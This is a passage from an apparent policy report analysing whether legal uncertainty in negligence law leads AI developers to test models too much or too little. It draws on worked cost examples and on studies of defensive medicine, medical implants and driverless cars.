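Slight uncertainty about the standard leads to about a week too much testing, but a lot of uncertainty leads to up to two weeks too little. The two pressures cancel when the standard deviation is about four weeks. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve and harm falls exponentially with testing, this turning point is always about 0.8 times the period over which testing removes 63 per cent of the harm, regardless of the sums of money involved. If that period were one week rather than five, a standard deviation of more than about 0.8 weeks would cause under-testing. Calfee and Craswell similarly concluded that too little care is most likely where ideal care would remove almost all the risk.

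Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found the same pattern in a laboratory. Their subjects chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the permitted limit would fall. They were more cautious than the ideal when the limit varied slightly, and less cautious than the ideal when it varied a lot. Even slight variation made individual choices erratic, which the model does not predict.

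The example assumes that the developer knows how much harm each week of testing prevents, cares only about average costs, can pay any judgment and loses nothing to rivals while it tests. It also assumes that everyone harmed sues and that more testing can only help the developer in court, although test results can be evidence against it. With a standard deviation of 15 weeks, about a third of the bell curve lies below zero, so the example implies about a one-in-three chance that a court would require no testing.

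Centring the curve on 6.9 weeks assumes that courts get the standard right on average, but hindsight may lead juries to require more. With a standard deviation of one week, a developer that expected juries to require two weeks more on average would test for 9.7 weeks instead of 8.0. With a standard deviation of six weeks, the same expectation would lengthen testing only from 6.3 weeks to 6.7. A modest change in the average requirement has little effect on a developer that is very unsure what juries will require.

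### Liability only for the harm that carelessness caused

Most of the pressure to over-comply comes from the threat of paying for all the harm. Mark Grady, and Kahan (1989) in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, objected that the law usually makes a careless defendant pay only for harm that proper care would have prevented.

In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) explains the objection with Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose the ideal fence is ten feet high, but every court mistakenly requires eleven. An owner with a ten-foot fence is liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since higher balls would have cleared the required fence too. Because ten feet is ideal, the extra foot costs more than the injuries it would prevent. The owner will therefore build ten feet and pay for those injuries, even though courts are certain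 to require eleven.

Suppose courts always required an AI developer to test for ten weeks. Extending testing from 6.9 weeks to ten would cost the developer $31 million and prevent $23 million of expected harm. If stopping at 6.9 weeks made it liable for only that $23 million, it would stop there and accept the liability. If it were liable for the whole $50 million of expected harm, including harm the extra testing would not have prevented, it would test for the full ten weeks.

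In Calfee and Craswell's model, uncertainty always leads to too little care under the narrower liability. In the worked example, the developer tests for 6.0 weeks when the standard deviation is one week, 4.7 weeks when it is six, and 4.2 weeks when it is fifteen. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, says more cautiously that the incentive to take excessive care becomes much weaker. Hylton (2015), in *Causation and Care in Tort Law*, argues that negligence can still produce too much or too little care once causation is taken into account, depending on the probabilities of the other events that help cause the harm.

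Schwartz suggests that courts may follow Grady and Kahan when they can separate the harm that proper care would have prevented, and hold the defendant liable for all the harm when they cannot. Courts can tell from the height of a ball whether a proper fence would have stopped it, but a chatbot's harmful answer does not show how much testing would have caught it. AI cases therefore look more like those in which defendants still have an incentive to over-comply.

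But that is true only if courts relax the ordinary rule that causation must be shown to be more likely than not. Suppose testing lowers the probability of an accident rather than its size. If a developer stops d weeks short of the standard and an accident follows, the probability that the missing weeks of testing would have prevented it is 1 − e^(−d/5), which exceeds one half only when d is more than 3.5 weeks. If courts relied on that statistic alone, a developer facing a known standard of 6.9 weeks could stop after 3.5 weeks and never pay damages. The relaxed rules of proof that Ramakrishnan describes would therefore remove a large incentive to test too little, but they would also restore the incentive to test too much.

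Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, proposes a simpler test, under which a careless party would be liable for any harm that would not have happened without its activity, which here means without the model. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $20 million of expected harm, while the model would cause another $30 million even with the precaution. Under the ordinary rule, the developer takes the precaution only if careless companies pay more than 50 per cent of the time, but under Shavell's test 20 per cent is enough, because the developer would owe for the whole $50 million. His model assumes that everyone knows what care the law requires. Where they do not, liability for the whole harm would bring back the pressure to over-comply.

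### Who sues, and what they recover

Many injured people never sue. In the worked example, if those who do sue recover only 30 per cent of the harm, full compliance costs the developer $69 million, while testing for 0.9 weeks and paying the claims costs $59 million. The developer therefore cuts testing by six weeks, even though it knows exactly what the standard requires.

Litigation costs can also encourage care. Schwartz points out that a victim sues only if the expected award exceeds the cost of suing. Extra care makes the victim less likely to win, so a developer may test more to deter lawsuits.

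Lawyers and regulators also tend to pursue the worst conduct. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* examines cases where a company that falls far short of the standard is more likely to face enforcement than one that narrowly misses it. Greater uncertainty makes it more likely that the company will turn out to be far above or far below the standard. The company gains nothing from being far above it, but being far below it makes punishment more likely, so uncertainty leaves the company worse off. The same happens if penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation, as punitive damages do.

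According to Baker and Raskolnikov, a company facing an unclear standard might take slightly more care or slightly less, and neither helps it much. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three-quarters of the businesses said they would pay higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. AI developers would likewise have good reason to complain about a vague standard even if it led them to test too little, so their complaints are poor evidence of over-compliance.

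Larger awards can correct for injuries that go uncompensated, but the right size depends on which harm the company owes for. A traditional formula divides the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer pays, so a company that escapes liability half the time should pay double. Calfee and Craswell showed that this works if the company owes only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, but that the multiplier should be smaller if it already owes for all the harm. With a standard deviation of six weeks, doubling the damages would move the developer from 6.3 weeks of testing to about 8.7, well past the ideal of 6.9.

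Some precautions, such as hiring an outside auditor, are all or nothing. Schwartz describes separate models for these choices, in which legal mistakes always reduce compliance. Suppose an audit costs $10 million and the developer faces a $50 million claim. If courts hold unaudited developers liable 45 per cent of the time and audited ones 30 per cent, the audit reduces expected damages by only $7.5 million, so the developer skips it.

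### Abandoning the model

So far the developer has chosen only how long to test, but it could also cancel the model. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, studied companies that can respond to legal risk by giving up a useful activity. In their example, a company wants to build a nuclear power plant with a safe design that needs no extra precautions. After an accident, a court might wrongly decide that the design was unsafe and that the company should have taken extra precautions. Because of this risk, some companies with safe designs won't build, even if the country would gain from their plants.

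The worked example can produce the same result. With a known standard, the developer spends $69 million on testing and owes nothing. When the standard is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one week, testing and expected liability total $86 million. If the developer expects to earn $80 million before these costs, the uncertainty turns a profit of $11 million into a loss of $6 million, so the developer cancels the model. If the model was worth a combined $150 million to everyone, including its users, society loses a net benefit of about $31 million, since testing and the remaining harm would have cost $119 million.

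Cancellation is sometimes the better outcome. If the same model were worth only $100 million to everyone combined, releasing it would do more harm than good. Under a known standard, the developer would still release it, because a careful developer pays nothing for the harm that remains despite its precautions. An unclear standard makes the developer pay for some of that harm, much as strict liability would, and so discourages the release.

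Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument depends on companies receiving less than the full value of what they make, as Ramakrishnan believes AI developers do. But the relevant value is that of a particular model minus the harm it does, which nobody knows for the riskiest models.

### Risk aversion and competition

A risk-averse company will pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a very large one. Calfee and Craswell showed that risk aversion increases over-compliance when the company must pay for all the harm, because extra care works like insurance against a finding of negligence.

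A developer that could buy real insurance would have less need to protect itself in this way. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that legal risk is hard to insure because one ruling can raise the required standard for all of an insurer's customers at once. Unrelated accidents are easier to insure because an insurer can spread their risk across many customers.

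Competition raises the private cost of delay. Suppose each week of testing also costs the developer $5 million in sales to rivals. If customers buy a similar model elsewhere, society loses little and 6.9 weeks of testing remains ideal, but the developer now treats each week as costing $15 million. If the standard is known, the developer still tests for 6.9 weeks, because falling short would cost far more. If the standard is uncertain, with a standard deviation of one week, competition reduces testing from 8.0 weeks to 7.7. With a standard deviation of six weeks, testing falls from 6.3 weeks to 4.7, and with fifteen weeks, it falls from 5.0 to 3.3.

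In this example, competition reduces testing most where the standard is least clear. When the standard is known, the developer's safety staff can cite it to resist a launch date that leaves too little time for testing. Without a clear standard, competition would tend to produce rushed launches like the one alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

Uncertainty can also be useful when developers' costs really differ. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) observe in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that a single known standard makes companies with very different costs take the same care, while an uncertain one lets those with higher costs take less. Suppose a developer's testing costs society $15 million a week, perhaps because it has to hire scarce experts. Its ideal testing period is 4.9 weeks. It would test for 6.9 weeks under a known standard, but for 4.7 weeks under an uncertain one with a standard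 deviation of six weeks, much closer to the ideal. Whether a short testing period is wasteful or sensible therefore depends on why each week is expensive.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests that competition can increase investment in safety. It models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because accidents raise their costs and put them at a disadvantage to their rivals. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of making its language model safer. The supplier's position is closest to that of a frontier developer, but the paper's main economic model doesn't make it liable for accidents and leaves out catastrophic ones.

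### When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. The cautious way has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable way has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Because the developer cannot lose more than it owns, the most it could lose is the same either way.

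Suppose the developer has $900 billion. Under strict liability, either accident would take everything it has, so its expected loss is $9 billion whichever release it chooses. The cautious release would reduce the expected harm to other people by $40 billion, but the developer gains nothing from that reduction, so it chooses the more profitable release.

Under negligence, caution could help the developer escape liability. If caution lowers the chance that a jury finds the developer careless from 90 to 60 per cent, the expected loss falls from $8.1 billion to $5.4 billion. The developer would then give up as much as $2.7 billion in profit to release the model cautiously. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could tell executives that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against bankruptcy, which they could not say under strict liability.

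The incentive is still small compared with the $40 billion of harm at stake. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible accident that would cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of the accident, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 per cent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 per cent. Moving from basic to comprehensive would cost $190 million and reduce expected harm by $1.8 billion, so society is clearly better off with the comprehensive programme.

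Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because its cost and expected loss total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. A negligence rule improves matters if a court would certainly accept the advanced programme as reasonable, because the developer can then pay $50 million for that programme and owe no damages.

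For a developer that simply minimises its expected costs, Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his claim that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. Even if a court would accept nothing less than that programme, the developer will stay with the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million, rather than spend $200 million to comply.

Legal uncertainty weakens even the incentive to adopt the advanced programme. If a court would certainly reject the basic programme, the advanced one is cheaper only if the developer believes a court is more than 60 per cent likely to accept it. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability when a developer may be insolvent, but only if the required precautions are cheap compared with the developer's assets and the developer can be fairly confident that a court will accept them.

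*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes the opposite side and argues for strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents, for which only the developer could be sued. An insurer could cover a limited sum more easily, and would have its own reason to demand precautions because it would have to pay for accidents. But the limit would also mean that the developer didn't account for much of the harm from the worst accidents, so the insurer would have to demand more care than its own losses justified.

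### What the theory predicts for testing and delay

The theory suggests that a company could test the same model too much for some dangers and too little for others, so it does not predict which error developers as a group will make. For a familiar danger, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, a developer may have a fair idea of what a jury would expect. If it might have to pay for all the harm, it will probably test somewhat longer than is ideal and release somewhat late. For a new danger with no agreed tests, it is more likely to stop testing early, especially if a rival is about to launch. For a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, the developer has too little reason to test, however clear the standard is.

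As court rulings clarify the standard, testing may overshoot the ideal before settling there. If early cases reduced the standard deviation from fifteen weeks to six and then to one, the developer in the worked example would increase testing from 5.0 weeks to 6.3 and then to 8.0. It would return to 6.9 only as the remaining doubt disappeared. *Probabilistic Compliance*, which sets out an alternative to the standard model, predicts that companies tend to comply more when uncertainty falls, and that they will comply less over time as they buy more legal advice.

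The length of a delay alone is weak evidence of whether a developer took too much care or too little. Eight weeks of testing is too much in the worked example, but it would be too little if expected harm started at $400 million, because the ideal would then be 10.4 weeks. A model that is never released may have been too dangerous, or it may have been useful but not profitable enough to justify the legal risk.

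To tell whether an unclear standard produces too much care or too little, researchers would need to know how widely developers' expectations about the standard vary and how quickly testing reduces harm. Developers' lawyers could estimate the range of testing that juries might require for a particular danger. Records of when evaluations found serious problems would help show how quickly further testing stops being useful, but would omit any dangers that every evaluation missed.

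Researchers would also need to know what share of injured people sue and win, and whether courts make careless developers pay for all the harm or only for the part that better testing would have prevented. They would have to divide the losses from a week's delay into testing expenses, benefits that users lose and sales that merely move to a rival. For the largest dangers, the developer's assets and insurance matter more than any of these. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that the theory had limited practical use because there was no evidence of how often courts made mistakes or how those mistakes changed people's behaviour.

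## What happened in other industries where the standard of care was unclear?

Researchers could test the theory directly by measuring whether companies in an industry took more or less care after the standard of care became harder to predict but damages stayed the same. Legislatures and courts rarely change only the predictability of the standard. They have often changed how much careless doctors and manufacturers must pay, or who can sue them, so most of the quantitative evidence is about the size of the liability. It comes largely from American medicine, where researchers can count millions of similar decisions, and from medical device makers.

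### What doctors say about defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor provides or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit. *The occurrence, types, reasons, and mitigation strategies of defensive medicine among physicians*, a 2022 review, explains that it includes ordering unnecessary tests and turning away risky patients. The equivalent for an AI developer would be testing a model for too long or withholding a useful one.

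Many doctors say they practise defensive medicine. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* cites a survey in which 93 per cent of Pennsylvania specialists at high risk of lawsuits said they did. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, 72 per cent said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes, and 67 per cent said the same of laboratory tests.

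These answers show that the practice is common, but not how much testing it adds. A surgeon who orders one defensive scan a year can give the same answer as one who orders several a day. Doctors also tend to dislike malpractice suits, which gives them a reason to blame the law for tests they would have ordered anyway. *Defensive Medicine*, a 2019 review, reports a detailed estimate that defensive care made up 2.8 per cent of American health spending in 2008, or about $55 billion. That share is much smaller than the surveys might suggest.

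The same review describes a study in which doctors who spent more faced fewer claims. Doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost $39,379 on average had a 0.3 per cent chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5 per cent for those whose patients' stays cost $19,725. The two groups may have had different kinds of patients. But doctors who noticed this pattern would have good reason to think extra care protects them in court, and this belief is what drives over-compliance in the theory.

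### Heart patients and soldiers

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, measured doctors' behaviour using records of all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. Between those years, some states had limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages. Where the reforms directly reduced liability pressure on doctors, medical spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

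The main weakness of this design is that states chose whether to pass the reforms. A state worried about medical costs might have limited lawsuits and cut spending in other ways at the same time. The study also covers only older heart patients. It tests the effect of the size of the liability, because a cap limits the damages for a mistake without clarifying what counts as one.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises a sharper comparison, which Frakes and Gruber made using the US military. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either case. Frakes and Gruber compared the care that active-duty patients received on and off base, and used the families to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied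 closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and the analysis concentrated on hospital inpatients. With either method, patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care, and they had 22 per cent fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients fared worse, but did not consider the results on quality conclusive.

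This study is probably the best evidence that liability makes careful professionals test more than their patients need. But soldiers are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering extra tests. The study also compares liability with complete immunity. Some of the extra 5 per cent would presumably remain even if every doctor knew exactly what a court would require, because doctors who can be liable, unlike those who are immune, have a reason to meet the standard.

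### Emergency rooms

Three states went further than capping damages and changed the standard of care. Texas made emergency doctors liable only for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness, in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina did the same in 2005. Lawyers in those states described the new rule as "virtual immunity", according to the medical news service MDedge.

*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared these three states with ten of their neighbours before and after the change, using about 3.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients from 1997 to 2011. It looked at advanced scans, hospital admissions and charges in each of the three states. Eight of these nine comparisons showed no reduction. In Georgia, charges per visit fell by 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2 per cent), but one modest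 fall among nine comparisons could be chance.

The reform lowered the standard and left less doubt about ordinary decisions. A doctor who skipped a scan of uncertain value might once have wondered whether a jury would call that unreasonable, but could now be fairly sure it was not gross negligence. If doctors had ordered scans mainly because they feared an unclear standard, they should have ordered fewer after the reform. In RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce "Defensive Medicine"* (2014), Waxman contrasted the result with doctors' own explanation for unnecessary tests and said "the story is more complicated".

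Emergency doctors may have kept ordering scans because they know little about their patients, have scanners close by and do not pay for the scans. They may also have done so out of habit, or because they did not trust the new law to protect them. The study covers only Medicare patients, so it could have missed a change in the care of younger people.

These findings can be consistent with those from the military, because Frakes and Gruber studied complete immunity and a wide range of inpatient tests, while Waxman and colleagues studied partial protection and a few measures of emergency care. Research on defensive medicine is similarly mixed overall. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, a 2020 study, notes that the size and direction of the estimated effect depend on how researchers measure legal pressure.

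### Doctors who had to follow a national standard

Doctors respond more clearly when the law changes the practice courts judge them against. American states once compared doctors with others in their own area, and many later switched to a national standard. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after the switch. The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent.

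Suppose doctors in one state perform an operation on 20 of every 100 patients with a condition, while the national rate is 30. Closing 30 to 50 percent of that gap would raise the state's rate to between 23 and 25. In a state with a rate of 40, closing the same share of the gap would lower the rate to between 35 and 37. The same legal change can therefore increase care in one state and reduce it in another.

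*Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) found the same convergence in county surgery rates, with a larger effect in rural counties. But states did not switch standards at random, and practices might have converged anyway as doctors trained and moved around the country.

Of the medical studies, this one comes closest to testing the standard itself, because the amount a careless doctor had to pay did not need to change. But the states replaced one benchmark with another, and neither was obviously clearer. The results show that professionals move towards a benchmark they can observe, but not what they do when there is none.

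Frakes and Jena suggest that damage caps have had so little effect on the quality of care because courts mostly hold doctors to customs they already follow. If so, changing the penalty gives doctors little reason to practise differently, but changing the required practice might.

Liability can also change customs. The neurosurgeon survey describes how doctors order spinal scans for back pain to protect themselves, until the scan becomes a standard part of the first examination and a doctor who omits it looks careless. The same could happen in AI if one company added an evaluation mainly for legal protection and courts later expected every developer to run it, as Hand expected the tugs to carry radios.

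### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Withholding a product can harm society more than testing it for too long, and medical implant materials are a clear example. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in June 1990. Its implants had begun to break apart inside patients. With Vitek gone, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the joints.

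Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced many similar suits. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other large suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they would not sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

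Galasso and Luo used patents filed between 1985 and 1995 to measure the effect on new devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have reduced demand directly, and compared other implants with non-implanted medical devices. After 1990, patenting of implants fell by 36 per cent relative to the other devices. American firms also cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline was due to patients losing trust in implants.

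A small model shows why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose that what a unit of material is worth to implant makers, after their development costs, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the material costs nothing to produce and carries no legal risk, the supplier earns most by charging 1/2, and half of the makers buy. If each unit brings an expected legal cost of l, the best price becomes

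p = (1 + l)/2.

When the legal cost l is 0.4, the price is 0.7 and only 30 per cent of the makers buy. Once l exceeds 1, no maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier does better to leave and serve its other customers. The legal cost includes damages, lawyers' fees, managers' time and the supplier's dislike of uncertainty, so a supplier may leave even if it expects to win every case.

The episode doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of greater liability. Galasso and Luo say that both increased, and their model is consistent with either explanation. The legal standard may not have been the main problem, since existing doctrines already protected suppliers of ordinary raw materials and DuPont won. But suppliers could still face years of litigation before a court applied those doctrines. In 1998 Congress exempted materials suppliers from liability if they took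 no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting of implants recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present that comparison as illustrative only.

The estimated cost of the lost devices is at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused. Patent counts also include some inventions that would never have reached a patient.

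### When liability encouraged safer products

The implant case is unusual, because liability more often seems to have increased research. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore found that large American manufacturers with higher liability costs in the 1980s generally spent more on research relative to their size, though the relationship reversed at very high liability costs. Galasso and Luo point out that liability makes a product more expensive to sell but also gives companies a reason to invent a safer one. Viscusi and Moore's comparison of different companies at one time does not establish that liability caused the research, because companies that do a lot of research may sell riskier products and so pay more for insurance.

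A later study by Galasso and Luo found a similar effect where the liability fell on doctors. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that states that limited doctors' liability had 14 per cent fewer medical device patents. A likely reason is that doctors who worry about lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries. Both studies compare different levels of liability, but neither measures how well people can predict the standard of care.

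Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During that time, patients brought 215,483 individual cases against 16 of them in mass litigation. While lawsuits over a type of device continued, which was about seven years on average, the defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type. The drop was about half as large for rivals selling the same type of device.

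New products began to appear again soon after the litigation ended. The defendants did not slow their work on other types of device, even closely related ones, and they kept filing patents. Devices that they introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries than earlier ones, but Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the rate of harm. They also found that the patents dealt with safety more often during the lawsuits, which supports the idea that the newer devices were safer.

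Uncertainty may explain part of the slowdown. A company can learn from a trial what safety standard courts and regulators will expect, so it has a reason to wait for the outcome before designing its next product. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because the plaintiff may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. An AI developer facing a lawsuit over one model could hesitate to change its safeguards for the same reason. However, the costs and distraction of litigation also slow a company down, and we cannot tell from the study how much each factor contributed.

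One legal change in the study did make the law clearer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court confirmed that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the strictest federal review. Lawsuits over these devices fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. But the ruling clarified the law by removing much of the makers' liability, so it can't show what effect clarity would have had if they had remained liable.

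For two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept some reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a database that the public could not see. The study also found that public reports made lawsuits against a company more likely, while additional hidden reports had no such effect. A company that publishes its safety problems can therefore expect more lawsuits, even if the problems are no worse.

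Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after the FDA stopped requiring advance review of some fairly low-risk medical devices, such as ventilator tubing, in the 1990s. The review had often shielded makers from liability, so removing it left them more exposed to lawsuits. Reports of harm from these devices then fell compared with similar devices whose rules had not changed. The drop was largest at bigger firms, which have more to lose in court because they cannot escape a large judgment through bankruptcy.

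This is encouraging evidence for negligence law, since the makers' products seem to have become safer after they went from fairly specific federal requirements to a more open-ended standard in court. But the same change also removed the cost of federal review and brought in new competitors, either of which could have affected safety. The devices were also established and their dangers familiar, so a maker of tubing could learn from years of injury reports what was likely to go wrong. An AI developer testing for a new danger has no such reports to learn from.

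### Uncertainty about a regulator

The study that comes closest to isolating the effect of uncertainty concerns a regulator, not a court. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first medical device of a new kind with those that followed. The first took 34 per cent longer to approve, or 7.2 months, and the delay cost more than 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was.

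The regulator's uncertainty about what to ask for seems to have hurt the first applicant, while later applicants benefited from what the regulator had learned. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that Stern also found smaller companies were less likely to go first. She suggested that timely guidance would remove some of the uncertainty.

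The first AI developer to face a new danger is in a similar position, because its rivals can later copy its tests or learn from its lawsuit. But a device maker cannot sell until the regulator decides, so Stern's 7.2 months mostly reflect how long the regulator took. A developer that faces only negligence law can release its model before it knows what the standard is, so it may respond to the same uncertainty by releasing early.

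### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest technical parallel to frontier AI, because their makers must also decide when a system that has learned from data is safe enough to use in public. But the evidence consists of separate incidents, and regulators and bad publicity influenced the companies as well as the law.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests and resumed them on a small scale that December. Fear of liability is only one possible explanation for the pause, because Arizona's governor also suspended the company's tests there. Uber settled with members of the woman's family soon after the crash, so no jury decided whether it had tested carefully enough.

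Tesla responded differently to a large verdict. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The driver had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, which suggests that even a company with experienced lawyers may badly misjudge what a jury will do. Tesla said it would appeal, and it continued to expand the robotaxi service it had launched in Texas that June.

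When Mercedes-Benz brought its Drive Pilot system to Nevada and California, it volunteered to accept liability for crashes that happened while the system was driving as designed. It limited the system to heavy traffic on certain motorways, at up to 40 miles per hour, in daylight and good weather. A company that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to choose such narrow conditions, although regulators and technical limits might have led Mercedes to similar ones.

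Only the Tesla case offers much evidence about legal uncertainty, and it shows how hard it is to predict a jury's decision more clearly than it shows any effect on testing. The Mercedes case involves a change in who pays. It also suggests that a company may respond to liability by restricting where people can use a system, which costs less than keeping it off the market entirely.

### What carries over to AI

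Liability would probably increase testing less at an AI company than the medical studies suggest. The patient's insurer usually pays for an unnecessary scan, and the doctor who orders it may earn a fee. A developer that tests for another month must itself pay for the staff and computing, and may lose customers to a rival. A scan that finds nothing also tends to protect the doctor, whereas an evaluation that finds a danger can become evidence against the developer if it releases the model anyway.

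Doctors have accepted practices to follow and malpractice insurance that pays most of the damages they owe. Frontier AI developers have no comparable set of accepted tests, and they could face losses far larger than an insurer would cover. Frakes's results suggest that if courts adopted a visible benchmark, such as the tests that most developers run, companies would move towards it. Developers that test less than the others would probably do more, but those that test more might cut back.

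The implant episode fits AI better in one respect, because a frontier developer, like DuPont, supplies a general-purpose input to many smaller companies that build their own products with it. If one of those companies goes bankrupt after an accident, the injured people will look for a defendant that can pay. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the companies building products are small. There are few frontier developers, so if several of them refused a particular kind of customer, that customer could be left with no good alternative.

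DuPont could easily leave the implant business because it earned almost nothing from it. A frontier developer earns its income from its models, so it would be more likely to block a small and risky use, such as medical advice, than to give up a whole model. It would be less likely to block a profitable use, since a rival could take those customers.

Researchers will struggle to measure these effects in AI as precisely as they did in medicine. Frakes and Gruber could detect a 5 per cent difference because they had millions of patients. The few frontier developers release only a small number of major models each year, and each model differs from the last. Even if legal uncertainty changed testing time by a fifth, researchers could easily miss the change because testing time also varies between models for other reasons.

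## Does fear of liability make developers test more, or avoid finding out?

Fear of liability can lead a developer to test more, or to avoid tests whose results it might regret. A developer can offer an evaluation that found nothing wrong with a model as evidence of care, as OpenAI has done in *Raine*. But if an evaluation reveals a danger, the developer must either pay to remove it or release the model knowing about it, which can bring punitive damages.

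Ramakrishnan points out that companies have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, which damages their reputation and attracts scrutiny even if nobody sues. Lawsuits can give them another reason, because a company's own research may help a plaintiff prove both that the product caused the harm and that the company knew it might.

### When it pays not to know

Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault in a model. Repairing the fault costs $50 million and removes the risk. Left alone, the fault has a 5 per cent chance of causing $4 billion of harm. Before anyone tests, the expected harm is

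0.2 × 0.05 × $4 billion = $40 million.

Testing, and repairing the fault if there is one, costs on average

$5 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $15 million.

Society therefore gains $25 million from the test. But the developer compares the $15 million with the damages it expects to pay if it doesn't test. If courts hold an untested developer liable for 30 per cent of such accidents, those damages come to $12 million, and the developer saves $3 million by not testing. If courts treat the failure to test as careless and hold the developer liable for 80 per cent of them, the expected damages rise to $32 million and the developer tests. Testing saves the developer money only when the share is above 37.5 per cent, which is $15 million divided by $40 million.

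| What the developer does | Chance of liability after an accident | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 30% | $12 million |
| Does not test | 80% | $32 million |
| Tests and repairs any fault | No accident | $15 million |
| Tests, but releases the model with any fault it finds | 90%, with damages doubled | $77 million |

In the last row, which includes punitive damages, a developer that has found the fault will repair it for $50 million, because releasing the model unrepaired would cost an expected $360 million in damages. If it had never looked for the fault, its expected damages would have been only $60 million at the 30 per cent rate. Punitive damages therefore give a developer a strong reason to repair a fault it knows about, but they also raise the expected cost of finding one.

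This matters most when repairs are expensive. If a repair cost $150 million, testing and any resulting repair would cost $35 million on average, and society would still gain $5 million. The developer would test only if it expected to be liable more than 87.5 per cent of the time, so it would not test even under the stricter courts in the example.

Real evaluations are also harder to interpret than this one. An evaluation may produce hundreds of worrying responses, and staff have to decide which matter. If they wrongly dismiss one and fix the rest, a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury a written record of the problem they left unfixed.

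### Makers of toxic products

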